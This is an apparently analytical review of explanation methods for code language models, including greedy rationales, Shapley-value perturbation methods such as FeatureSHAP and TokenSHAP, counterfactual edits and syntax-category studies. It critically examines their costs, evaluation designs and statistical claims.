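The Java study used BART-large, in which an encoder reads the existing class and a decoder writes the test one token at a time. Khati and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Methods2Test, a dataset that pairs Java methods with their tests. They computed rationales first from the class to the test and then, separately, among the tokens of the test.

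### Thirty samples and one global table

The Python study used four sets of 100 prompts each. Prompts in the first set contained a function's signature and part of its body, and those in the second also included the docstring. The third set contained only the docstring and signature, and the fourth only the docstring. The model completed each prompt 30 times, producing 3,000 snippets per set and 12,000 in total.

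The repeated trials capture the randomness of code generation. Greedy search always returns the same rationale for a fixed model and text, so any difference between trials must come from newly generated code. Thirty completions of one prompt show how much the results vary between completions. They don't measure variation between prompts, so another 100 functions could give quite different results even if the range across the trials were narrow.

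The 30 trials in the Java study do not look independent. Khati and colleagues report that the generated tests shrank from an average of 83 tokens to 46.55 by the 30th trial, but fresh samples from the same model and prompts should have about the same average length in every trial. Something may have carried over from one trial to the next, in which case the trials contain less information than 30 independent ones would.

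The last step, which the papers call reduction, combines the matrices of all snippets and trials into one table with categories as both rows and columns. The user chooses the summary statistic. Suppose a cell has the value 0.5 in 40 snippets and 0 in the other 60. The mean is 0.2, the median is 0 and the maximum is 0.5. If the zeros come from snippets in which the category never occurred, and the user leaves those out, the mean is also 0.5. Before comparing two cells in a global table, a reader has to know which statistic was used and whether such snippets were left out.

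Palacio and colleagues used bootstrapping to obtain at least 100 values for each rare category. Bootstrapping resamples existing observations, so a category with five observations still has only five, though its bar or cell in a chart looks as well supported as the others.

### What the search costs

Khati and colleagues say greedy rationalization takes less computation than KernelSHAP, a widely used method that estimates each token's contribution by running the model with many combinations of tokens missing. By their count, KernelSHAP needs 2p + 2048 model calls for an input of p tokens, or 3,048 calls for 500 tokens.

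Greedy search needs about p calls for the first token of a rationale, p − 1 for the second, and so on. A rationale of m tokens therefore takes

mp − m(m − 1)/2

calls. At 500 tokens, six rounds need 2,985 calls, just below KernelSHAP's figure. The seventh brings the total to 3,479. The saving depends on both the length of the input and the size of the rationale:

| Tokens in the rationale | Greedy search needs fewer calls for inputs of |
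|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any length |
| 3 | up to 2,050 tokens |
| 4 | up to 1,026 tokens |
| 5 | up to 685 tokens |
| 6 | up to 515 tokens |
| 7 | up to 413 tokens |
| 10 | up to 261 tokens |
| 20 | up to 124 tokens |
| the whole input | up to 65 tokens |

With up to 65 tokens of input, greedy search always takes less computation by this count. For codeparrot-small, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens, it also takes less whenever a rationale of four tokens or fewer is enough. A longer rationale can remove the saving if the context is long enough. The rationale for `else` has seven tokens, so the saving there would end at 413 tokens of context. Greedy rationales can be much longer. Vafa and colleagues report averages of 7.8 tokens on analogies and 18.9 on passages of English prose with GPT-2 Medium. At 19 tokens, the saving ends at 130 tokens of context.

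According to the documentation of SHAP, the software library that contains KernelSHAP, the 2p + 2048 evaluations in this comparison are only the default. Users can set a lower number and accept noisier estimates, or a higher one for more stable results. Calls to the model also vary in how long they take. Early in a greedy search the input has only one or two tokens, and an implementation that actually removes the other tokens can process such inputs faster than long ones.

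The amount of computation also grows with the number of predictions. The 2025 paper gives a worst case of O(T²) for a sequence of T tokens, which is right for a single target. Filling the whole matrix requires a search for every target, so its worst case is O(T³). For example, with a prompt of 100 tokens, 50 generated tokens, and a rationale of seven tokens for each generated token, greedy search needs 42,525 calls, and separate KernelSHAP runs at the default setting need 114,850. Over 12,000 snippets of that size, greedy search would take about 510 million calls.

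KernelSHAP can explain several outputs of a model at once, and a left-to-right model can compute the probabilities of all 50 generated tokens in a single pass over the finished text. One KernelSHAP run over the 100 prompt tokens could therefore score their contributions to all 50 predictions with 2,248 calls, about a nineteenth of what greedy search needs. That run would not measure how the generated tokens influence each other, which CodeQ's matrix includes.

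## Removing or changing parts of the input to see what matters

Perturbation is another way to find out what a prompt contributes. It involves changing part of the prompt, running the model again and comparing the outputs. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs so, unlike ASTrust and CodeQ, it works on closed models that return only text.

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. It can mislead when parts contain overlapping information. Suppose the model can write the same body for the counting function from either the function's signature or the comment above it. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the model needs at least one to write the function.

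### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members according to what each one adds. Here the members are parts of the prompt, and the winnings are the similarity between the model's new output and its original one. The following similarities are invented, for a prompt that consists of a docstring, a signature and the first lines of the body:

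| Parts the model sees | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| docstring | 0.4 |
| signature | 0.3 |
| body | 0.1 |
| docstring, signature | 0.9 |
| docstring, body | 0.5 |
| signature, body | 0.4 |
| all three | 1 |

The amount the docstring adds depends on which parts are already in the prompt. It adds 0.4 on its own, but 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 after the signature. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all possible orders of the parts. Three parts have six orders. The docstring adds 0.4 in three of them and 0.6 in the other three, so its value is 0.5. The signature gets 0.4 and the body 0.1. The three values add up to 1, the difference between the full prompt and no prompt. In the earlier example, where a comment and a signature repeat each other, each would get 0.5.

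*Genshin* (2024), a paper that scores tokens in this way for text classification, gives the general formula, here with v for the similarity:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of all parts, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain part i. The term in brackets is what part i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before part i.

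Trying every subset soon takes too long, so most methods estimate the value from a sample. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits a linear model with one coefficient per part to the sampled results. The coefficients of the parts present should add up to the language model's score with those parts. A subset with k of the n parts has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must match the scores for the empty and full inputs exactly. If KernelSHAP uses every subset, it returns the exact Shapley values, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the table above.

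Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapted Shapley values to generated text. They remove tokens from a prompt and measure how similar the model's new response is to its response to the full prompt, based on shared words, with rare words weighted more. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that do not. Because each average weights its prompts equally, the score can differ from the Shapley value even when the sample includes every subset of tokens.

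### Larger parts and whole outputs

Vitale and colleagues present FeatureSHAP in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. It applies this approach to parts of a prompt that a programmer would recognise. FeatureSHAP is a rival to ASTrust and CodeQ but not fully independent of them, because Denys Poshyvanyk co-authored the papers on all three.

A component called the splitter divides the input. For prompts in English, GPT-4.1-mini cuts the text into pieces such as a summary, a requirement or a description of the output, and the software checks that the pieces join to form exactly the original text. For source code, Tree-sitter finds the function's declaration and its top-level statements. The counting function would have four parts: the declaration, `count = 0`, the whole loop, and the `return` line. These parts are much coarser than CodeQ's tokens, so the faulty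 `=` would share a score with everything else in the loop.

FeatureSHAP deletes parts of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. It uses CodeBLEU to compare programs and BERTScore, which measures closeness in meaning, to compare summaries. Vitale and colleagues chose not to use test results because the programs generated from the original and altered inputs could both fail, which would make them look equivalent.

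The English splitter can give different results for the same prompt. Over ten runs on each prompt, the most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, but for at least one prompt it appeared in only two runs. One author also split 400 prompts by hand. Disagreement with these splits, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.121 for the splitter and 0.259 for cutting at the ends of sentences.

The experiments tested code generation on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and code summarization on 846 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and the closed model GPT-4.1-nano.

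FeatureSHAP used leave-one-out in these experiments, although its name refers to Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt define as using only the prompts with one part missing. Consistent with this, FeatureSHAP used an average of seven altered prompts per code-generation task, whereas a prompt with seven parts has 128 subsets.

FeatureSHAP requires much less computation than TokenSHAP, which needed about 142 altered prompts for the same tasks. With GPT-4.1-nano, a FeatureSHAP explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP.

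However, leave-one-out brings back the problem of overlapping parts. Vitale and colleagues write that if a requirement gets a negligible score, either the model ignored it or it was unnecessary. A third possibility is that another part of the prompt repeats the requirement. A developer who deleted both copies because each had a low score would lose the requirement altogether. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that docstrings, signatures and code are often related and that this can distort the scores, but they leave measuring these interactions to future work.

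### Testing with irrelevant text

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and measured what share of the total score it received. They inserted a nonsensical sentence in one test, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and part of a different prompt from the same benchmark in another. They kept only cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so they knew the inserted text was irrelevant.

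The tests compared FeatureSHAP with random scores and with TokenSHAP, using the sum of TokenSHAP's token scores for each part. The second test also included a comparison with GPT-5-mini, which was asked to judge how much each part mattered. The table gives the range of mean scores for the inserted text across the four models, where lower is better.

| Inserted text | Task | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
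|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonsense | generation | 0.010–0.029 | 0.044–0.102 | not tested | 0.161–0.180 |
| nonsense | summarization | 0.017–0.049 | 0.041–0.097 | not tested | 0.173–0.194 |
| from another prompt | generation | 0.009–0.025 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| from another prompt | summarization | 0.017–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP had a lower mean than TokenSHAP in every case, and its median was always 0. GPT-5-mini had a lower mean than FeatureSHAP in three of the eight comparisons. As noted in the paper, GPT-5-mini can detect an out-of-place sentence without any information about how the tested model used it.

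These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the way the cases were selected almost guarantees a low score for the inserted text. Removing that text restores the original prompt, which gives the same output in every test case, so the similarity is 1, the highest possible. Under leave-one-out, no other part can score lower than the inserted text. One passage in the paper refers to calculating exact Shapley values, and to excluding prompts with more than 12 parts for that reason, but this conflicts with the stated sampling ratio.

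The comparison with TokenSHAP has a similar bias. The selection only ensured that the complete inserted sentence had no effect on the output. TokenSHAP removes one token at a time from that sentence, and the garbled sentence that remains might well have an effect.

The test also cannot show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts correctly. A method that always gave the whole score to the first part of the original prompt would get a perfect result. Vitale and colleagues accept that a low score for irrelevant text is necessary but not sufficient. The selection also left few cases for some models, such as GPT-4.1-nano, which had only 54 code-generation prompts in the second test.

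### The survey

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people to rate six FeatureSHAP explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs, three for each task. They call the participants practitioners but recruited them through their own academic network. Eighteen were PhD students, eight were master's students, and only seven worked in industry.

The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. They could not observe what the model had used, so their ratings measure how plausible the highlights seemed. They also saw no other kind of explanation, so there is no way to tell whether they would have rated random highlights much lower.

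One participant commented that they might mistakenly accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others. Another planned to rewrite the prompt after seeing that the model had put little emphasis on the part about regular expressions. The survey did not measure whether anyone made better decisions with the explanations.

### Choosing the parts and the measure of similarity

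Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence on these choices in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. They tested MExGen, a general method for text, on English summaries and question answering, so the results may not carry over to code.

MExGen first scores large units, such as sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring units into phrases or words and repeats the process. This gives detail about the parts that matter without scoring every word in a long document. A syntax tree could provide similar levels for code, from functions down to statements and expressions, although a unit that scores low at first is never split.

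Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several ways to measure how much a model's output changes. If the model provides probabilities, MExGen can measure how probable the original output still is after the input changes. If the model returns only text, MExGen has to compare the old and new outputs, for example with BERTScore.

The choice of measure affects the explanation considerably. For summaries by one model, the sentence rankings based on BERTScore and on another measure of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between rankings based on probabilities and those based on text ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. Two people using different measures could therefore disagree about which sentences mattered most to the same output.

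Text similarity can be especially misleading for code. Suppose removing one requirement makes the model write `!=` instead of `==` in the counting function. The program would then count every character except the right one, but most of its text and structure would stay the same, so the requirement could get a low score under CodeBLEU. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that another measure might produce different scores, but they did not test this because it would have meant repeating the whole analysis for each measure.

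Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked their explanations by deleting the highest-ranked text first and measuring how quickly the output changed. They scored each ranking over the first 20% of tokens, with higher scores being better. MExGen's best version beat PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, scoring 13.8 against 9.4 on one set of news summaries. Its leave-one-out version was never more than 2.5 points behind its best version, which suggests that FeatureSHAP's shortcut may often be good enough. But the check also works by deleting text, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the methods it evaluates.

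MExGen did better on the same check than asking the model to rank the parts of its own input. With DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two models tested this way, MExGen scored 12.7 on one dataset and 14.1 on the other, while the model's own rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5.

Explanations based on probabilities held up best across different measures in the automated tests, but people did not necessarily prefer them. In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought the explanations based on BERTScore described the model better, while 35% chose those based on probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the study measured only participants' perceptions.

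### Deleting or replacing

All of these methods delete text, so the output may change simply because the input is broken. Deleting a docstring usually leaves a valid program, but deleting the declaration of the counting function leaves its body wrongly indented, which is a syntax error in Python.

The methods deal with this in different ways. Greedy rationalization relies on fine-tuning the model. One version of MExGen removes only a few units at a time to keep the input close to the original. Vitale and colleagues accept the problem as inherent in perturbation and note that earlier work does the same.

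*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) replaces tokens to find a small edit that changes the model's answer. Such an edit is called a counterfactual explanation. In one example, a model at Facebook predicts that a code change will slow a program down. The model would not have made that prediction if `genHandle` had been `genSimple`. The explanation points the developer to one function call and suggests what kind of change would help.

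A counterfactual edit must change both the model's answer and the correct answer, and the edited program must look like code that someone might have written. An edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct one is an adversarial example. The software cannot check whether the correct answer has changed because it has no access to that answer. Cito and colleagues assume that when an accurate model's answer changes, the correct answer has usually changed too. They also found that when an explanation made no sense to users, the prediction was often wrong.

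To find natural replacements, the method hides one or more tokens and fills the gaps with a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. It then tests whether any replacement changes the classifier's answer. If none does, it tries larger sets of tokens, starting with the most promising. It changes every occurrence of a name together, since renaming a class in only one place would break the program. The search took from about 30 seconds to 10 minutes, depending on the size of the code change.

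Three Facebook employees judged 30 explanations and found 25 of them useful. With the explanations, they could tell whether the model's prediction was right in 26 of the 30 cases. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

Cito and colleagues also compared replacement with deletion, using reasons that experts had written for 11 code changes. Replacement won or tied in 10 cases. Deletion won or tied in two and found no explanation in four. But the selection of cases favours replacement, because the researchers started with 30 and removed those in which their own method had found no explanation of five tokens or fewer.

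### Why counterfactuals suit classifiers

The Facebook models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a code change would slow a program down or whether a test plan needed a screenshot. A change in such a prediction is easy to identify, and the classifier's numerical score helps determine which edits the search develops further.

A model that generates code has no single opposite answer. Almost any edit to the prompt might change a variable name or a comment in the output, and most of these changes would be uninformative. One solution would be to ask a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the generated counting function uses `==` in its condition, and then search for a small edit to the prompt that turns `=` into `==`. If the software samples tokens at random, though, the answer may change without any edit, so the search would have to run each version of the prompt many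 times.

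## What measurements over many code samples show

A counterfactual edit explains a single prediction. To describe models in general, the William & Mary group applied ASTrust and CodeQ to many programs. In *Protocode*, Bodla and Yang later applied similar syntax categories to newer models.

### Twelve older models

Palacio and colleagues ran ASTrust on twelve open models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models' training data ended in 2021, so their scores are no guide to current models. They are still useful for checking what category scores can show, because each model's size and training data are public.

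The test code came from commits to popular Python projects on GitHub during 2022. Palacio and colleagues chose commits from after the training period so that no model could have memorised them. The ASTxplainer paper describes the dataset as 50,000 snippets from new and updated methods. An updated method may consist mostly of lines years older than the commit, so some of the test code could still have been in the training data. This would favour the models that had seen the most Python.

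The table gives the median scores of four models. GPT-Neo-125M was trained mostly on ordinary text. The other three are CodeGen models with two billion parameters each. The "nl" version was also trained mostly on text, the "multi" version is "nl" trained further on several programming languages, and the "mono" version is "multi" trained further on Python.

| Category | GPT-Neo-125M | CodeGen-2B-nl | CodeGen-2B-multi | CodeGen-2B-mono |
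|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Data Structures | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Functional Programming | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Operators | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Data Types | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
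| Natural Language | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

GPT-Neo-125M has the lowest overall score of the twelve models and CodeGen-2B-mono the highest. The gap between best and worst categories is 0.42 for GPT-Neo-125M and 0.21 for CodeGen-2B-mono, so the better model also performs more evenly across categories. According to the ASTxplainer paper, CodeGen-2B-mono's scores also varied less, between about 0.7 and 1.0, while those of the models trained on text ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

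Natural Language has the lowest score in all twelve models, though in one it ties with Data Types. Palacio and colleagues suggest that this category needs more context than the prompts provided, or that the training data contained too little of it, but they tested neither idea. In their breakdown for CodeGen-2B-mono, the model scored 0.89 on identifiers and 0.78 on strings but only 0.49 on comments, which pulled the category down. A simpler explanation may be that programmers can word a comment in many ways, so even an excellent model would give the actual wording a low probability. The three scores average 0.72, close to the category's 0.73, which suggests that comments count about as much as identifiers in the category score, even though most programs contain far more identifiers.

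The paper's explanation for Data Types is also doubtful. The explanation is that Python programmers rarely declare types and that types tend to appear early in a snippet, where a model has little context. But the category includes the node types `integer` and `float`, which in Tree-sitter's Python grammar are numbers written in the code, such as the 0 in `count = 0`. To predict one of these, a model has to guess a value rather than a type.

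### Training data and size

Training on code raised the CodeGen models' overall scores more than increasing their size did. The comparison is fairly clean because the models share an architecture and come in two sizes. Training on code raised the score from 0.65 to 0.84 at two billion parameters and from 0.55 to 0.73 at 350 million. Making the model almost six times larger added only 0.10 or 0.11 at each stage of training. CodeGen-350M-mono, at 0.73, also outscored GPT-Neo-2.7B, which scored 0.62 with nearly eight times as many parameters.

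Palacio and colleagues compare GPT-Neo-125M with CodeGen-2B-mono to illustrate the effect of model size. The largest difference was for the keyword `finally`, whose score was 0.90 higher in the larger model. They attribute this to scaling, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Iterations was the only category in which the CodeGen models did worse after training on code. The two-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.77 when it was trained on several programming languages, then recovered to 0.81 with further training on Python. The smaller model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.69, then rose to 0.73. The group's suggestion that models learned `for` and `while` from English could explain the high starting scores but not the fall. Perhaps learning the different loop syntax of other languages made the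 models less confident in predicting Python's, which would also explain the partial recovery, but this would need a separate test. The category scores were useful here because the overall score rose at every step and did not show the fall.

### Disagreement with CodeBLEU

Palacio and colleagues also had the models complete code and used CodeBLEU to compare the completions with the original code. All scores were low, between 0.139 and 0.196. The 110-million-parameter codeparrot-small scored 0.194, higher than CodeGen-2B-mono's 0.181, even though CodeGen-2B-mono did better in all ten ASTrust categories. Palacio and colleagues take such differences as evidence that ASTrust provides information that CodeBLEU does not.

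However, most of the disagreement comes from one family of models. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the overall confidence score and CodeBLEU is 0.51, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. Without the three CodeParrot models, it is 0.96. These three have the highest CodeBLEU scores but the lowest scores on BLEU-4, which measures only textual overlap, so the two comparisons with the reference code also conflict. Something unusual about the text these models generate, such as its length, might explain this better than their knowledge of syntax, but the paper does not look into it.

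CodeBLEU also evaluates code that the model wrote, while the ASTrust scores concern human-written code. The study did not run the generated programs, so it cannot show which score better identifies models that produce working code.

### Protocode and newer models

*Protocode* aims to choose good worked examples for the prompt and to show which parts of the generated code those examples influence most. Bodla and Yang studied six models, from Qwen2.5-Coder with half a billion parameters to CodeLlama with seven billion. The other four, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Falcon 3 and StarCoder, have about a billion or fewer.

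The examples come from a dataset of 75,000 synthetic programming tasks with solutions in nine languages. For each task, the code model produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the task and its solution. Bodla and Yang then train a small neural network to map these vectors into a space of about 50 dimensions, with two goals:

- **Separating the languages.** Each language has its own reference point, called a proxy. Training moves examples towards the proxy of their own language and away from the others.
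- **Preserving local structure.** The method approximates the data with small flat pieces and uses them to calculate a similarity s for each pair of examples. Training then moves the distance between the two examples towards 2(1 − s), so identical examples should end up together and completely dissimilar ones at a distance of 2.

After training, the example closest to each proxy becomes the prototype for its language. The prototypes serve as worked examples in the prompt. The evaluation used 378 Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, although at most one of the nine prototypes can be in Python. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

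| Model | No examples | With prototypes | Additional problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.048 | 0.059 | 4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.042 | 0.058 | 6 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.063 | 0.068 | 2 |
| StarCoder-1B | 0.040 | 0.050 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.116 | 0.122 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.116 | 0.122 | 2 |

Prototypes helped every model, but only by two to six problems out of 378, and the tables include no margin of error. Other ways of choosing examples often made results worse. Choosing diverse examples, for instance, cut CodeLlama's result from 0.116 to 0.035, but gave Llama 3.2 its best result, 0.061. Bodla and Yang also tried other settings of their own method on models where it had done worse than its competitors. If the tables use the best of these settings, the comparison is biased towards prototypes.

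The pass rates are so low that the set-up may have caused many of the failures. Without examples, CodeLlama solved only 2.1% of the problems at the first attempt. When most programs fail, a category score for the generated code mostly describes faulty programs.

For the syntax analysis, Bodla and Yang multiply a vector for the prototypes, zₐ, by the vector for each generated token, zᵢ, and take the gradient of the result with respect to the token:

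∇ (zₐ · zᵢ) = zₐ

The gradient is meant to measure how strongly the prototypes influenced the token. But the equation shows that it equals the prototype vector for every token, so all tokens in a program should get the same score. Averaging identical scores by syntax category cannot produce different averages. The published differences must therefore come from a step the formula does not describe, or from an implementation that departs from it.

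*Protocode*'s chart shows data structures and functions among the highest-scoring categories for all six models, and exceptions as the lowest. Bodla and Yang conclude that the models are less dependable for code with a lot of exception handling. Even if the formula worked as intended, a low score would only mean that the prototypes had little influence on that category, and a model could write good exception handling without them. The chart also cannot update ASTrust's results, in which exceptions were the second-highest category for CodeGen-2B-mono, because the two studies measure different quantities.

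### Does codeparrot-small prefer shallow syntax?

In CodeQ's best-known result, Khati and colleagues report that codeparrot-small, one of the models in the ASTrust study, relies far more on shallow syntactic patterns, such as indentation and punctuation, than on program logic. They base this on how often the greedy search selected tokens from each category. The table gives results for prompts with a signature and part of the function body. Counts are averages per trial, and the last column is the median rationale probability, which the paper uses to measure influence.

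| Category | Times selected | Median influence |
|---|---|---|
| errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| expression | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| operators | 5,340 | 0.066 |
| conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| asserts | 162 | 0.036 |
| bool | 112 | 0.101 |
| exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

The largest category is "errors", the text that the parser could not place. It makes up about a third of all selections in the programming-language categories, which makes it hard to say what kind of syntax the model preferred. Docstrings are a less likely cause of these errors than in the other prompt sets, because these prompts did not include the function's docstring. The prompts did contain functions cut off partway, and the model may have added broken code of its own.

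The paper's text does not match its table. In the text, "structural" is the most common category by a large margin, with about 1.19 million selections across the trials, compared with about 341,000 for "expression". In the table, "expression" has more selections than "structural", and the average for "structural" would total about 2.07 million selections over 30 trials.

A more basic problem is that common tokens have more chances to be selected. The search chose structural tokens about 265 times as often as loop tokens. If the text also contained 265 times as many structural tokens, the model would have shown no preference, and if it contained more than that, the model would have used loop tokens more readily. Because the paper describes no adjustment for how often each category occurs, the counts don't show which one the model favored.

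A fair baseline would account for the position of tokens in each snippet as well as their number. A token at the start of a function is available for every later prediction, but one near the end for only a few. The parentheses and names in a signature therefore have many more chances to be selected than a loop keyword in the body. For each rationale, the baseline would draw the same number of tokens at random from the text before the prediction and count how often each category came up. If the greedy search selected loop tokens much less often than this random draw did, that would be evidence that the model makes little use of them.

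The tokens being predicted also matter. Much of a program consists of names, brackets and line breaks. A model predicting a closing bracket should attend to the opening one, so relying on syntax is the right strategy there. Khati and colleagues themselves describe reliance on local syntax as a logical strategy for generating code. To find out whether the model fails to use program logic, researchers would need to look at predictions that depend on it, such as the choice between `<` and `<=` in a loop condition.

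The influence column suggests almost the opposite of the counts. The median is 0.092 for loops and 0.064 for structural tokens, and it is higher still for bool and exceptions. These figures do not show that the model relies more on logic, because they depend partly on the order in which the greedy search selected the tokens and on how easy the target is to predict. For example, `for` is often followed a little later by `in`, which is easy to predict, and this could give loop tokens a high median. Some categories are also very small. Exceptions averaged 43 selections per trial, with a standard deviation of 52 and a median of only 16.

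Most of the tokens in the rationales were names, general syntax and text that the parser could not place, so a programmer who reads CodeQ's output should expect to see mostly these. The counts show only what the rationales consist of, not whether the model selected these tokens in preference to loops and conditions.

### The claim about noise

Khati and colleagues also argue that grouping tokens into categories brings out a clear signal in noisy data. One piece of their evidence is that the median influence was below 0.012 for tokens and about 0.06 to 0.07 for most programming-language categories, roughly a sixfold increase.

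Grouping alone cannot raise medians this way. If at least half of the values in each small group are below 0.012, at least half of the values in any larger group made from them must be too. The two sets of medians therefore seem to come from different values. Perhaps the second calculation left out zeros and other very small values. Removing the lower half of a set of numbers makes the old upper quartile the new median, and the upper quartile of the token-level figures was about 0.066. Leaving out the lower half would produce almost exactly the increase that the paper reports, without any change in the influence of the tokens.

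The second piece of evidence uses Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the result is in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. Khati and colleagues calculated the entropy of the selected tokens before and after replacing them with their categories.

| Prompt | Tokens | Categories | Change |
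|---|---|---|---|
| signature and part of the body | 18.18 | 9.74 | −46.4% |
| docstring, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | −52.2% |
| docstring and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | −52.2% |
| docstring only | 19.82 | 9.93 | −49.9% |

They conclude that the categories capture "genuine, structured reasoning patterns". But entropy can never rise when someone merges outcomes. The entropy of the tokens is the sum of two parts, the entropy of the categories and the uncertainty that remains about the token once its category is known:

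H(token) = H(category) + H(token | category)

The last term cannot be negative, so the entropy of the categories can at most equal that of the tokens. Suppose a model selects `for`, `while`, `if` and `else` equally often, which gives 2 bits. Grouping the two loop keywords and the two conditional keywords reduces this to 1 bit, a fall of 50%. The meaningless pairs `for` with `else` and `while` with `if` also give 1 bit, so a large fall does not show that the categories are meaningful. Khati and colleagues could have compared their categories with random groups of the same sizes, but that would not help in this example, because groups with the same total frequencies have the same entropy. They would need a different measure, such as whether a token's category helps predict what the model writes next.

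The reported entropy values are also too high for the stated calculation. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the maximum for the paper's 30 categories is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The paper reports 9.74 to 9.98 bits, which would require at least about 855 to 1,010 outcomes. The selections were also far from evenly spread, and the average counts for the first prompt type give an entropy of about 3.0 bits, compared with the reported 9.74.

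Counting pairs of categories, with one as the source and the other as the target, would give up to 900 outcomes and a maximum of 9.81 bits, but three of the four reported values are higher. The token figures are also too high. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give at most 16.6 bits, but the lowest reported figure is 18.18, which would require about 297,000 outcomes. Khati and colleagues may have treated each occurrence of a token as a separate outcome, in which case the entropy would depend largely on the amount of data. The paper does not state how many outcomes went into either calculation. Until someone clarifies this, the entropy figures cannot be used as evidence for the categories.

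### How dependencies change with the prompt

Khati and colleagues compare CodeQ's global tables across the four prompt types and conclude that codeparrot-small relies on syntactic patterns when the prompt is mostly code, and makes more use of meaning when the prompt includes an English description. The following table gives some of the mean influences, with the source category first.

| Source → target | Signature and part of body | Docstring, signature and body | Docstring and signature | Docstring only |
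|---|---|---|---|---|
| asserts → asserts | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| exceptions → punctuation | 0.647 | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.196 |
| functional → asserts | 0.000 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| asserts → exceptions | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.490 |
| loops → loops | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| loops → return | 0.254 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.203 |
| nouns → oop | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.185 |
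| punctuation → loops | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.087 |

Two patterns that the paper cites do not look like a gradual shift from syntax to meaning. The paper takes the influence of functional constructs on asserts, which is 0.289 with the second prompt type, as a sign of a transition towards reasoning about meaning, but this influence returns to 0 with the two prompt types that depend more heavily on the docstring. It also takes the influence of nouns on object-oriented code, which is 0.185 with only a docstring, as evidence that natural language became more important. That influence was already 0.138 when the prompt had no docstring, and it nearly disappeared with the two prompt types in between.

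The largest changes tend to involve rare categories. Asserts and exceptions had few selections with the first prompt type, and each prompt type used only 100 prompts, so a handful of unusual functions could account for a value such as 0.490. Punctuation was far more common, and its influence on loops hardly changed. A value of 0.000 may mean that one category had no influence on the other or that the two rarely occurred together. Ranges based on resampling whole prompts would help show which changes are larger than expected by chance.

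Even a reliable change might not reflect a different strategy. With only a docstring in the prompt, the model has to write the entire function, so any rationale made of code must come from what it has just written. The functions it writes may also contain different constructs from those in the other prompt sets. Researchers could separate these effects by measuring the rationales for the same target code after each type of prompt.

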